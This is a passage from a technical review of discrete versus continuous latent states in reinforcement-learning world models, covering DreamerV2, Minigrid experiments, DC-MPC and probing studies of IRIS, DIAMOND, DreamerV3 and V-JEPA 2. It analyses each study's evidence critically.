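The autoencoders in the last two sections learned from still images. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, and its world model must also predict how the latent state will change. Researchers have compared discrete and continuous latents here too, but they measured how well the model predicts or the agent performs, not whether the latents separate factors.

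### The latent state of DreamerV2

DreamerV2 learns to play Atari video games by practising inside its own world model. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, gave it a latent state with two parts. The recurrent state $h_t$ is a vector of continuous numbers, which the model updates at every step without randomness. The other part, $z_t$, consists of 32 categorical latents with 32 values each:

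$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

The encoder $q$ takes the current image $x_t$ as input, while the predictor $p$ predicts the same latents without it. As one-hot vectors, the 32 latents form a list of 1,024 entries, exactly 32 of which are ones. They can carry at most 160 bits per frame. The decoder and the reward predictor receive both $h_t$ and $z_t$.

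The agent practises on rollouts of 15 steps, in which $p$ supplies every new $z_t$. An inaccurate $p$ would therefore teach the agent to play a different game. To keep $p$ accurate, Hafner and colleagues split the KL term of the VAE into two differently weighted parts, which they call KL balancing:

$$0.8\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{StopGradient}(q)\,\|\,p\big) + 0.2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathrm{StopGradient}(p)\big).$$

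The first part moves the predictor towards the encoder, and the second moves the encoder towards the predictor. The first part has the larger weight, so the predictor adjusts more than the encoder, and a poorly trained predictor does less damage to the encoder.

DreamerV2's latent state is only partly discrete, since its recurrent state $h_t$ is continuous and can hold any factor. Suppose the gridworld agent picks up the key and pickups never fail. Then $h_t$ can encode that the agent has the key before the encoder processes the next image, and the categorical latents $z_t$ may or may not repeat this information. A disentanglement score computed on $z_t$ alone might therefore suggest that the model doesn't represent the key. The lamp, however, flickers at random, so $h_t$ can't predict a flicker, and information about it can enter the latent state only through $z_t$.

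DreamerV3 keeps this combination of a recurrent state and categorical latents (*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, 2026). It learns more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, according to *CausalDreamer*.

### Categorical against Gaussian latents on 55 games

The original Dreamer agent had Gaussian latents. Hafner and colleagues put Gaussian latents back into a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2 and trained a separate agent for each of 55 Atari games. The categorical version scored higher on 42 games, lower on 8, and within 5 per cent of the Gaussian version on the other 5, which the researchers counted as ties.

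They also removed other parts of the agent. In the table, the mean score is a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game. The remaining columns show the number of games on which each change lowered the score, raised it or made little difference.

| Version | Mean score | Lower | Higher | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | 0.25 | | | |
| Gaussian latents | 0.19 | 42 | 8 | 5 |
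| Ordinary KL term, without balancing | 0.16 | 44 | 6 | 5 |
| Latents learn nothing from rewards | 0.24 | 22 | 15 | 18 |
| Latents learn nothing from images | 0.01 | 51 | 3 | 1 |

Categorical latents raised the mean score by about a third, and the gain was fairly consistent. KL balancing had a slightly larger effect, and learning from images had a far larger one than either.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness, because Gaussian latents also differ from categorical ones in capacity, sparsity and how gradients pass through the random sample. It also doesn't test disentanglement, since Hafner and colleagues measured only game scores. A categorical latent that encoded the key and the door together could have helped the agent as much as two separate latents.

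### Four hypotheses about the cause

Hafner and colleagues say that they do not know why categorical latents helped, and they offer four hypotheses. One is that categorical latents can represent several distinct outcomes. Suppose a pickup succeeds nine times out of ten, and the encoder stores the result in one Gaussian latent, at +1 for success and −1 for failure, with a noise level of 0.1. The predictor must cover both results with a single bell curve. The best choice has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.61, and the average KL divergence is

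$$\log_2\frac{0.61}{0.1} \approx 2.6 \text{ bits}.$$

A categorical predictor can assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an average log loss of only 0.47 bits. In a rollout, about 29 per cent of the Gaussian predictor's samples would also fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where the encoder almost never puts a real frame. The agent would then train on states that represent something between a key and no key.

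The encoder can reduce this problem by adding more noise. At a noise level of 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.64 bits, but a decoder would confuse success and failure in about 1 per cent of samples. The disadvantage of Gaussian latents is therefore smaller than the first calculation suggests, but it doesn't disappear.

Hafner and colleagues express the same idea by saying that a mixture of categorical distributions is again categorical, which is true of a single latent. But DreamerV2 has 32 latents and predicts each one separately from $h_t$, so it cannot represent a random event that changes two latents together. As with the failed pickups in the section on identifiability, this somewhat favors an encoder that lets each random event change only one latent. It can't explain the difference between categorical and Gaussian latents, though, because the Gaussian predictor also treats its latents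 separately. An encoder could also avoid the problem by merging several random events into one 32-valued latent.

The other three hypotheses concern sparsity, optimisation and sudden events. The latent vector has only 32 ones among its 1,024 entries, and this sparsity might help the model generalise. The straight-through gradient leaves out a factor that would otherwise rescale it, which might prevent gradients from exploding or vanishing. Finally, categorical latents may suit abrupt changes in Atari games, such as when the player enters a new room or a collected item disappears.

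None of the four hypotheses requires separate factors. Friede and colleagues' grid argument links discreteness to separation, but it depends on the categories being ordered, and DreamerV2's are not.

### World models for Minigrid

The Atari ablation changed too many things at once to distinguish between these hypotheses. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) compared latents under more controlled conditions, using three small environments from Minigrid, a collection of gridworlds: an empty room, a room with a gap in a wall, and a room with a key and a locked door. The last is much like the six-by-six gridworld from the first section, but without the lamp. The three environments have only 64, 172 and 292 states. The two harder ones replace one action in ten with a random one.

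Meyer and colleagues collected a million transitions from random walks and trained three autoencoders on the images:

- An ordinary autoencoder produced dense, continuous latents.
- A fuzzy tiling autoencoder turned each number into a soft version of a one-hot vector, which made its latents sparse but still continuous.
- A VQ-VAE produced codebook indices, which the researchers wrote as one-hot vectors.

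They then froze each autoencoder and trained a small transition model on its latents. All the models could use a small extra categorical variable to choose among possible outcomes, so even the continuous models could represent both a successful and a failed pickup. The difficulty with bell curves therefore cannot be the main explanation for the results.

To test the models, Meyer and colleagues ran a fixed policy for 30 steps in the real environment and in each model, with 10,000 episodes of each. At every step they computed the KL divergence between the distribution of real states and the distribution of predicted ones. Suppose the agent holds the key in 90 per cent of real episodes after ten steps, but in only 60 per cent of predicted ones. Looking only at the key, the divergence is

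$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.33 \text{ bits}.$$

This test suits random environments, where a single predicted episode can differ from a real one without being wrong. However, it compares the distributions one step at a time, so errors could cancel if the agent lost the key in some predicted episodes and gained it without picking it up in equally many others.

All the models tested did equally well in the empty room. With the gap in the wall, the continuous models seldom predicted that the agent would get through, and their divergence rose from about step 14. With the key and door, they failed earlier and had trouble predicting that the agent would pick up the key or pass through the door. The one-hot model was better at predicting these two events, which are rare in random walks and happen at most once per episode.

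Rare events also cause errors in much larger models. *CausalDreamer* builds on a 350-million-parameter version of Dreamer 4, a later model in the Dreamer family. This version was trained on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks, and its developers attribute its false predictions mainly to gaps in that data.

The advantage of one-hot latents on Minigrid also depended on the size of the transition model, which had three layers of 64 units each, or 32 in the environment with the gap. When Meyer and colleagues enlarged the layers, all the methods eventually became equally accurate. When they shrank the layers, the accuracy of the continuous models fell faster. Enlarging the continuous latent state didn't help, even from 256 numbers to 9,216, the size of the one-hot code. The continuous latents thus contained enough information to predict the key and door, but small networks made less accurate predictions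 from them than from one-hot latents.

### The same codes as indices and as vectors

A VQ-VAE might keep different information from an ordinary autoencoder, so Meyer and colleagues trained two transition models on the output of the same VQ-VAE. One received the index of each codebook entry as a one-hot vector, and the other received the entry itself, a vector of continuous numbers. The codebook had 64 entries of 64 numbers each, so both inputs had the same size. The model given one-hot vectors predicted far better.

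The two inputs differ only in how they present the code's values to the network, so neither better separation of the factors nor discreteness can explain this result. An index and its codebook vector determine each other, so each piece of the code carries the same factors in both versions. If the VQ-VAE had merged key and door into one piece, both transition models would have received the merged piece. Both inputs are also discrete, with only 64 possible values per piece.

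The experiment kept separation constant, so it does not show that separate factors are useless. Meyer and colleagues also did not measure how well the VQ-VAE separated the factors. In the main experiment with the key and door, each latent had 1,024 possible values, more than the number of states in the environment, so a single latent could in principle have encoded the complete state, with every factor merged.

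Meyer and colleagues attribute the result to one-hot codes being sparse and binary, which is plausible, though the details are less certain. If the 64 codebook vectors are linearly independent, a single linear layer can turn them into one-hot vectors. Both transition models could then represent the same functions of the code, and the one-hot version's only advantage would be that it is easier to learn from. The discrete models in the main experiments also begin by converting each value into 64 learned numbers, so the rest of the network works with dense vectors. These vectors are learned for predicting transitions, not for reconstructing images.

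Rounding is another possible explanation. After every step of a rollout, the one-hot model keeps only the most likely value of each latent. If it gives the right value a probability of 0.8, rounding restores the exact code and the next step starts without error. A model that outputs a vector close to the right codebook entry passes its small error on to the next step, unless it rounds too. The paper describes this rounding for one-hot codes but not for codebook vectors.

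Sparsity alone is probably not enough, because the sparse but continuous latents of the fuzzy tiling autoencoder also fell behind in small models. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test binary and sparse codes separately. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) uses bit vectors as latent states, which would allow such a test because bit vectors are binary but need not be sparse.

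### Agents that learn from the same latents

Meyer and colleagues also trained agents on the three kinds of latents, this time without a world model. Every 40,000 or 100,000 steps, depending on the environment, they rearranged the walls and objects, so the agents had to keep adapting. The table gives the average reward per layout with its 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Latents | Gap in a wall | Key and door |
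|---|---|---|
| Learned from rewards only | 28 ± 5 | 14 ± 2 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 382 ± 33 | 866 ± 94 |
| Fuzzy tiling autoencoder | 574 ± 57 | 1,033 ± 130 |
| VQ-VAE, one-hot | 674 ± 21 | 1,324 ± 64 |

These results favour one-hot codes, but the agents began learning only after the autoencoders had trained for an initial period. In an earlier experiment with fixed layouts, where agents and autoencoders started learning together, the VQ-VAE did worst of the three autoencoders because it learned more slowly. The VQ-VAE's advantage is therefore greatest when an agent keeps learning long after it has acquired a good code.

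The researchers also varied the sparsity of the VQ-VAE's code while keeping model size constant. Agents reached the goal fastest when the code had seven 0s for every 1, and both denser and sparser codes did worse. This is more direct evidence that sparsity matters, but it concerns learning a policy rather than predicting transitions.

### Ordered codes for continuous control

*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether discrete latents also help when the state varies continuously, as a robot's joint angles do, instead of in whole cells, like positions in Minigrid. The agent, DC-MPC, receives numerical measurements of simulated bodies instead of images. The largest body, a dog, has 223 measurements and 38 continuous action variables.

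The latent state usually has 512 latents, each made of two numbers. Scalar quantization rounds one number to five permitted values and the other to three, which gives 15 codes per latent. For an encoder output $x_i$ and $L_i$ permitted values, the rounded number is

$$\mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L_i/2 \rfloor \tanh(x_i)\big),$$

which the model then rescales to lie between −1 and 1. With $L = (5, 3)$, an encoder output of (0.6, −0.9) becomes (1, −1) after rounding and (0.5, −1) after rescaling. As in Tripod, the grid of codes is fixed.

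The transition model treats prediction as classification. For each latent, it assigns a probability to all 15 codes. Over a rollout, training minimises

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H} \gamma^{\,j}\Big[-\log p(c_{j+1} \mid \hat c_j, a_j) + \big(R(\hat c_j, a_j) - r_j\big)^2\Big],$$

where $c_{j+1}$ is the encoder's code for the next real observation, $\hat c_j$ is the model's own prediction so far, $r_j$ is the reward and $R$ is the reward predictor. The main experiments use $H = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. At each step the model samples a code and passes gradients through the sample with the Gumbel-softmax. There is no decoder.

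When DC-MPC plans its actions, it averages the codes, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one. If (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 0) are equally likely, it continues from (0.5, −0.5), which is not one of the 15 codes. This works because the codes are ordered, so a point between two of them has a sensible meaning. With averaging, however, the latent state is no longer strictly discrete when the agent chooses an action.

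### Discreteness, classification and sampling

Scannell and colleagues changed one part of this design at a time on 20 tasks, ten from the DeepMind Control Suite and ten from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Agents with rounded latents, still trained with squared error, learned from clearly fewer steps than agents with continuous latents. Replacing squared error with classification improved the results further only when combined with sampling, so Scannell and colleagues attribute this second gain to sampling during training.

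Sampling did not help continuous latents in the same way. Transition models that predicted a Gaussian, or a mixture of three Gaussians, sometimes learned faster on the DeepMind tasks but did far worse on Meta-World. Since the mixture can also represent several outcomes, that ability cannot fully explain the advantage of discrete codes.

The researchers also put their latent state into TD-MPC2, which normally uses continuous latents. Performance improved somewhat on the DeepMind tasks and stayed about the same on Meta-World. They also removed the softmax that normally limits the range of TD-MPC2's latents and changed the weights of its losses, so the results don't show the effect of discreteness alone.

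Across 30 DeepMind tasks, 45 Meta-World tasks and 5 tasks with simulated muscles, DC-MPC generally matched TD-MPC2, and it did clearly better on the dog and humanoid tasks, which have the most complex bodies. Scannell and colleagues used three to five random seeds per task and tuned some settings for individual tasks, so the results on individual tasks are less certain than the overall pattern.

The DC-MPC paper cites QLAE as a reason to expect quantization to organise the latent space, but its experiments measure rewards and do not test whether the latents separate factors. DC-MPC allows each latent only a few values, which seemed to matter for QLAE. But its 512 latents can carry about 2,000 bits, and the dog and humanoid tasks use twice as many latents. So much capacity puts little pressure on the model to store each factor only once.

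### Why one-hot codes won in one study and failed in the other

Scannell and colleagues compared three ways of representing the 15 codes: as two ordered numbers, as a one-hot vector, and as a single label from 1 to 15. The transition model always used the ordered numbers, and only the inputs to the reward predictor, the policy and the critic, which estimates future rewards, varied. With one-hot vectors, the agent learned in as few steps as with ordered numbers on every task except Humanoid Walk. Training was much slower, however, because 512 latents take 7,680 entries as one-hot vectors but only 1,024 as ordered numbers. Labels often did worse, since a single number cannot preserve the order along two axes.

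The agent failed to learn when the transition model received one-hot vectors. This seems to contradict Meyer and colleagues' findings, but the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Meyer and colleagues | Scannell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Images of a gridworld | Measurements of a simulated body |
| Vector for each code | 64 learned numbers, in no particular order | Two fixed, ordered numbers |
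| Encoder | Trained on images, then frozen | Trained together with the transition model |
| Vector model's output | A predicted vector | A probability for each code |
| Better input for the transition model | One-hot | Ordered numbers |

Some of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from one-hot vectors, which don't preserve the order of values. If a joint turns by the same small amount at every step, a network given ordered numbers can learn one rule, such as "add 0.5", but a network given one-hot vectors has to learn separately what follows each value. Order doesn't help with a variable that has only two values, such as whether a door is open. The learned codebook in the Minigrid study had no useful order, so one-hot vectors lost little there, while in the other study they discarded an order that was useful.

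The type of task cannot fully explain the difference. DreamerV3 gives its transition model one-hot latents and still learns some continuous-control tasks. When Scannell and colleagues replaced these latents with their ordered codes, DreamerV3 did about equally well on two easy tasks, Reacher Hard and Walker Walk, and failed with either encoding on Dog Run and Humanoid Walk. They attribute the failures to its decoder, which has to reconstruct irrelevant details. Adding a decoder to DC-MPC also worsened its performance on Dog Run and Humanoid Walk, though they weighted all the losses equally, and a better balance might have reduced the effect.

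One-hot latents may need another training signal for the encoder, such as reconstruction through a decoder. In DreamerV3 and the Minigrid study, the encoder learned what to store from image reconstruction, whereas DC-MPC's encoder learns only from rewards and from predicting its own future codes. Gradients can move the numbers in an ordered code slightly up or down, but one-hot entries provide no such direction. This would explain why one-hot inputs failed only in DC-MPC, but Scannell and colleagues did not test it.

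Another experiment suggests that unordered vectors can work if the model predicts probabilities. Scannell and colleagues replaced their fixed grid with a learned codebook of 256 vectors. On Humanoid Walk, this version came close to the original when the planner averaged the vectors but did much worse when the planner sampled them. On Reacher Hard, sampling was better. The vector model in the Minigrid study had to output the vectors themselves, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Neither paper tests ordered codes in a Minigrid model or one-hot codes in DC-MPC with a frozen encoder, so it remains unclear how much each of these differences matters relative to the others.

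### A small counterexample from Breakout

Discrete latents do not always help. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Understanding the Effects of Discrete Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mitrea (2024) compared categorical and continuous latents on a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout with no randomness. The models learned only from five million recorded frames, and a planner then used each model to choose its moves. The average score was about 6.5 with continuous latents and about 4 with categorical ones.

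The discrete model was also harder to train and tended to learn latents that were easy to predict but contained too little information about the game. On unseen transitions, its total prediction error was lower than the continuous model's, mostly because it was better at predicting when an episode would end. The continuous model was better at predicting images and rewards, which seem to matter more for planning. The model with the lower total error can therefore be the worse one for planning.

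Mitrea suggests that sampling adds unnecessary randomness in a game without chance. That may be true of this model, but Scannell and colleagues found that sampling during training helped in deterministic environments too. Their model, DC-MPC, stops sampling when it plans, whereas Mitrea's discrete model continues, which could explain the different results. Mitrea's thesis covers one game with three seeds per model, and computing limits restricted the search for good settings. It is weak evidence against discrete latents in general, but it does show that they don't always have an advantage.

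### Comparisons from 2026

In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), replacing categorical latents with Gaussian ones reduced a driving agent's final performance. The paper suggests that categorical latents are more expressive and stable, but as with DreamerV2, the drop in performance does not identify the cause.

*Beyond Visual Fidelity* (Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison, although its models predict image patches instead of learned latents. The main environment is a version of Pac-Man on an eight-by-eight grid with three randomly moving ghosts. The categorical models divide each frame into sixteen patches of two by two cells. Since a cell has seven possible states, a patch has $7^4 = 2{,}401$ possible values, and each value is a separate token. The continuous models predict the colours of the same patches. Neither encoding loses any information.

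Parisot and colleagues also varied whether a model generates the next frame patch by patch or refines the whole frame over several passes. They trained all four combinations on the same data and checked 64-step rollouts against the rules of the game. The continuous models predicted the player and the board almost as well as the categorical models did, but made more mistakes with the ghosts, some of which disappeared. The categorical models followed the rules for longer and needed less training compute.

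This comparison largely rules out the rounding explanation from Minigrid, at least for Pac-Man. The continuous models rounded every predicted pixel to the nearest permitted colour before the next step, so small colour errors could not build up. The categorical models still performed better.

A model can follow the rules and still get the probabilities wrong. For example, if a ghost is equally likely to go left or right, a model that always sends it left never breaks a rule but gives the wrong probability for both moves. Always choosing the most likely token produced the longest valid rollouts, while sampling tokens patch by patch gave the most accurate probabilities. The continuous models sometimes had more accurate probabilities than the categorical model that refined whole frames, even though they broke more rules.

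The categorical models also did better over long rollouts in a 3D maze. Parisot and colleagues mention that Mousakhan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite for driving video, where continuous prediction worked better. The tokens in that study lost some visual detail, so the difference may come partly from image quality rather than from how well the models predicted changes in the scene.

The Pac-Man tokens are an unusually clear example of good prediction without disentanglement, because the code is known exactly. One token can stand for a patch with the player in one corner, a ghost in another and pellets in the remaining cells. The code is therefore not modular, since each token carries information about several factors. It is also not compact, since the player's position is spread over all sixteen tokens. The categorical models that used this code still predicted the game better than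 the continuous models did.

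## What probes find inside trained world models: IRIS, DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and V-JEPA 2

Most world models learn their own codes, unlike the models that used the Pac-Man tokens, so researchers have to work out what the codes contain after training. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tried to do this with probes, interventions, and sparse or discrete codes added to an existing model. They give good evidence that factors can be read from trained models, but much less evidence that the models represent those factors separately.

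### Reading the ball and the paddle from IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In IRIS, a VQ-VAE turns each frame into a four-by-four grid of tokens, each with 512 possible values, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates each new frame by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Its network shrinks the image in stages to a bottleneck and then enlarges it, while skip connections carry detail past the bottleneck.

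Zhang took 10,000 frames from each game, read the true positions and scores from the console's memory, and trained two kinds of probe on the layers of both models. One was a linear ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and the other was a small neural network. The table gives the $R^2$ in Breakout at the best layer, on frames held back from training.

| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
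|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A negative $R^2$ means the probe did worse than always guessing the average. The ball is therefore much easier to read from either model than from raw pixels. A linear probe reads the paddle and the score almost perfectly from raw pixels, so the near-perfect results for them in the models are no evidence that the models learned anything. Describing the ball's height as "linearly decodable" also overstates how well the probe reads it, because at an $R^2$ of 0.58 the typical error is still 65 per cent of the error from guessing the average. Probes did better in Pong, where the linear $R^2$ for the ball reached 0.97 in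 IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND, perhaps because Pong has no bricks.

Zhang's other controls are hard to interpret. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an $R^2$ of about −0.5, a sign of heavy overfitting. Probes on a random model did worse, at about −1.2. They failed even on the score, which is plainly readable in the pixels, so this baseline is easy to beat.

In IRIS, a probe on the VQ-VAE's encoder already reached an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and probes on the transformer layers scored between 0.84 and 0.85. In DIAMOND, the linear probe's score was negative in the early stages, rose to 0.81 at the bottleneck and fell afterwards. At one late stage a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so the position was still encoded there, but nonlinearly. Zhang suggests that the bottleneck has to represent the game's state because the skip connections carry the visual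 detail around it.

The flat result for IRIS means that the encoder produced nearly all the information the probes measured. Zhang proposes that the encoder handles positions and the transformer handles change over time. That is plausible, but probes for positions in a single frame can hardly test the claim about the transformer.

### Pushing IRIS along a probe's direction

A readable factor may be one that the model never uses. To test this, Zhang changed the hidden state $h$ at layer 5 of the IRIS transformer to

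$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w,$$

where $\hat w$ is the linear probe's weight vector rescaled to length 1, and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after. The divergence rose with the size of $\alpha$, with a correlation of 0.97 for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. For a small push in any direction that affects the output at all, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the push:

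$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\alpha^2\, \hat w^\top F \hat w,$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to the hidden state. If the values of $\alpha$ are evenly spaced, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15/16} \approx 0.97$ whatever the direction. A random direction could have given the same result, and Zhang reports no such control.

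The size of the effect is more informative than the correlation. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.002 means that on average at most about 3 per cent of the probability moved between tokens, so the push along the ball's direction hardly changed the predictions. The experiment measured how much the predictions changed but did not test whether the predicted ball had moved.

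Zhang then examined the transformer's 40 attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. All of them were fairly selective, and the four most selective concentrated on different regions of the picture. Zhang takes this as a sign that heads specialise in game objects. But the attention maps are averaged over many frames, so a head that always attends to the bottom row would look like one that follows the paddle. Showing that a head follows an object would require evidence that its attention moves when the object moves.

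Finally, Zhang replaced one token at a time with zeros, an average or a random codebook entry. All three methods gave nearly the same ranking of tokens. Replacing the first token, which covers part of the score and the bricks, had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. Its position at the start of each frame's sequence could make it important regardless of its content. The effect of replacing a token correlated moderately with its distance from the ball in Breakout (0.56) and hardly at all in Pong (0.13).

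### What a comparison of IRIS and DIAMOND can show

Comparing IRIS, which has discrete tokens, with DIAMOND, which is continuous, doesn't isolate the effect of discreteness, because the two models also differ in architecture, training objective and what they predict. DIAMOND predicts images and has no latent transition model, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider note. IRIS's input tokens are discrete, but the hidden layers of its transformer produce continuous vectors, so comparing those layers with DIAMOND's means comparing two sets of continuous activations.

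The two networks' scores for the ball also differ little. The best linear scores are within 0.04 of each other in both directions, and the best nonlinear scores are equal for horizontal position. The clearest contrast is that one network has a flat profile and the other a peaked one, which Zhang attributes to architecture.

A closer test of discreteness would probe a single VQ-VAE just before and just after rounding, or train the same transformer on rounded and unrounded vectors. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of control to study a different question. It compares robot world models trained with the same diffusion transformer, data and actions, which differ only in the encoder, an optional compression step and the matching decoder. Some encoders came from autoencoders trained to reconstruct pixels. Others, such as V-JEPA 2.1, came from models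 trained to produce features useful for recognising what a picture or video shows.

A robot policy running inside the world model succeeded on 34 per cent of trials when the encoder was V-JEPA 2.1 and on 17 per cent when it was an ordinary VAE, according to two vision-language models that scored the videos. Compressing V-JEPA 2.1's latents from 1,024 numbers per patch to 96 left the success rate about the same, so the size of the latent state does not explain the gap. The encoders still differ in training data and objective, and the study does not compare discrete latents with continuous ones.

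Nilaksh and colleagues probed both latents encoded from real frames and latents predicted by the world model. Their probe predicted the robot's action from the change between latents. With the VAE, its outputs had a correlation of 0.51 with the true actions for encoded latents and 0.48 for predicted ones. Probing both separates the information the encoder supplies from the information the transition model preserves, which Zhang's single-frame probes could not do.

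### Positions are easier to read than motion

Zhang's probes did not test for the ball's velocity, which a model needs to predict the next frame of Breakout. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM for velocities and found them harder to decode than positions. In a follow-up on CartPole, they gave pixel-based models the true velocities as an extra input. The table shows how this affected the probe's velocity error and the latent rollout consistency (LRC) ten steps ahead. The velocity error is given as a share of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

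| Model | Velocity error, before / after | LRC, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 9.5% / 8.1% | 63.8% / 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 11.5% / 1.9% | 29.6% / 80.8% |
| LeWM | 10.2% / 1.3% | 96.7% / 99.6% |

Adding velocities to the input made them easy to read from TD-MPC2 and LeWM and improved both models' predictions. DreamerV3 made little use of the added velocities. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest this is because its encoder receives them but its predictor does not.

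Better latent states did not reliably produce better agents. LeWM's reward rose only from 151 to 178 out of 1,000. One version of TD-MPC2, which received a single frame and the true velocities, earned a reward of 865, and velocity could be read from its latent state with an error of only 1.8 per cent. Yet its predictions 30 steps ahead were nearly worthless, with an LRC of 5 per cent. The policy and value networks may make up for a poor transition model.

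A probe score can also look excellent and still be too low for control. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the pictures with an invertible nonlinear mixture of the true state, LeWM solved CartPole with one mixing layer, at a position error of about 0.5 per cent, but failed with two, at an error above 1.5 per cent. It also failed with pixels, at an error slightly above 1 per cent. Velocity errors probably contributed, but a position error of 1 per cent alone would have given a researcher little reason to expect failure.

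### Small memory circuits in DreamerV3

Some factors are absent from the current frame, such as a key that the agent saw in another room. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) used probes to test whether DreamerV2's recurrent world model remembers the walls and objects of a maze. Because a probe can guess part of a layout from what is visible now, the baseline was a VAE that encodes only the current image. The recurrent models beat this baseline, though only barely on the walls of the larger, 15-by-15 maze, and fell well short of perfect memory.

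In the workshop paper *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) report that DreamerV3's memory representations are sparse and that small subnetworks, called circuits, act on them. They found the circuits with a differentiable extraction method. Such methods usually give each parameter an adjustable number between 0 and 1, train these numbers to preserve performance with as few parameters as possible, and then round each one to 0 or 1 to form a binary mask. The smallest circuits that kept full task performance contained 0.16 per cent of the original parameters.

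Despite this striking figure, the complete agent may also rely on other parameters. Sobotka and colleagues also found that applying the masks improved undertrained models. Choosing a mask can therefore add something that the network's weights had not yet learned, so part of an extracted circuit's performance may come from the mask search. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how large that part is.

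Sobotka and colleagues tested the circuits' function more directly by using them to guide gradient-based edits to the model, which produced the intended behaviour 90 per cent of the time on average. These edits change the network's weights, whereas a latent intervention changes only one state. Their success is good evidence that the circuits influence behaviour, but showing that the memories are separate also requires checking for side effects. If an edit meant to make the agent forget where the key is also makes it forget where the door is, the two memories share a circuit, even though the edit succeeded.

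Sparsity does not settle this either, since the merged code for door and key is very sparse when written as a one-hot vector.

### Eight symbols for V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2 is a video model trained on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the latents of hidden regions. It has no decoder, so we can't inspect its latents by turning them back into pictures. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) tried to make them inspectable by adding vector quantization after training. The encoder on its own does not take actions as input, so it is only one part of a world model in the sense used here.

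Liu passed 16 frames from each video through the frozen encoder, which produces 1,568 vectors of 1,024 numbers. Each vector describes a small patch over two frames. A trainable linear layer reduces each vector to 256 numbers. The shorter vector is then rescaled to length 1 and assigned to the nearest of eight codebook entries. The most common entry becomes the symbol for the whole video. Liu used up to ten videos for each of five actions and compared pairs of actions that differ physically.

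| Intended variable | Actions compared | Videos without the main symbol | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp angle | Archery / bowling | 0% / 10% | 0.0001 |
| Object shape | Kite flying / high jump | 10% / 0% | 0.0001 |
| Movement over time | Archery / marching | 0% / 30% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |

The same symbol was the most common for all five actions, and each comparison depends on the few videos that received a different one. With ten videos per action, 10 per cent is a single video. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives $p = 1$ for a difference of one video in ten and about 0.21 for three in ten. The published p-values are much smaller because, as Liu acknowledges, the tests treat patches as independent although each video supplies 1,568 of them. Liu puts the effective sample size at about nine or ten per action.

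Liu reports the mutual information between symbol and action as 0.036 bits in the first two comparisons and 0.117 bits in the third. Calculating it from the shares in the table gives 0.052 and 0.169 bits, so the published values seem to be in natural units (nats) instead of bits. Identifying which of two equally common actions a video shows requires 1 bit of information. The symbol provides about 5 per cent of that in the first two comparisons and 17 per cent for marching.

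Even a reliable difference between paired actions would not isolate the intended variable. Archery and bowling, for example, differ in grip, but they also differ in setting, since most archery videos are outdoors and bowling takes place indoors. Liu acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these differences and calls the action pairs proxies.

Liu's central claim is that any structure in the symbols must come from V-JEPA 2, because the encoder is frozen and the quantizer never sees a label. Part of this is correct. Processing a signal can't add information about its source, so

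$$I(\text{symbol};\ \text{action}) \le I(\text{latents};\ \text{action}) \le I(\text{video};\ \text{action}).$$

A difference between symbols must originate in the videos, but it need not reflect anything V-JEPA 2 learned. Quantized raw pixels could also distinguish a green field from a bowling lane, and so could the outputs of an untrained encoder. Liu's baseline used random noise as input, which rules out neither explanation.

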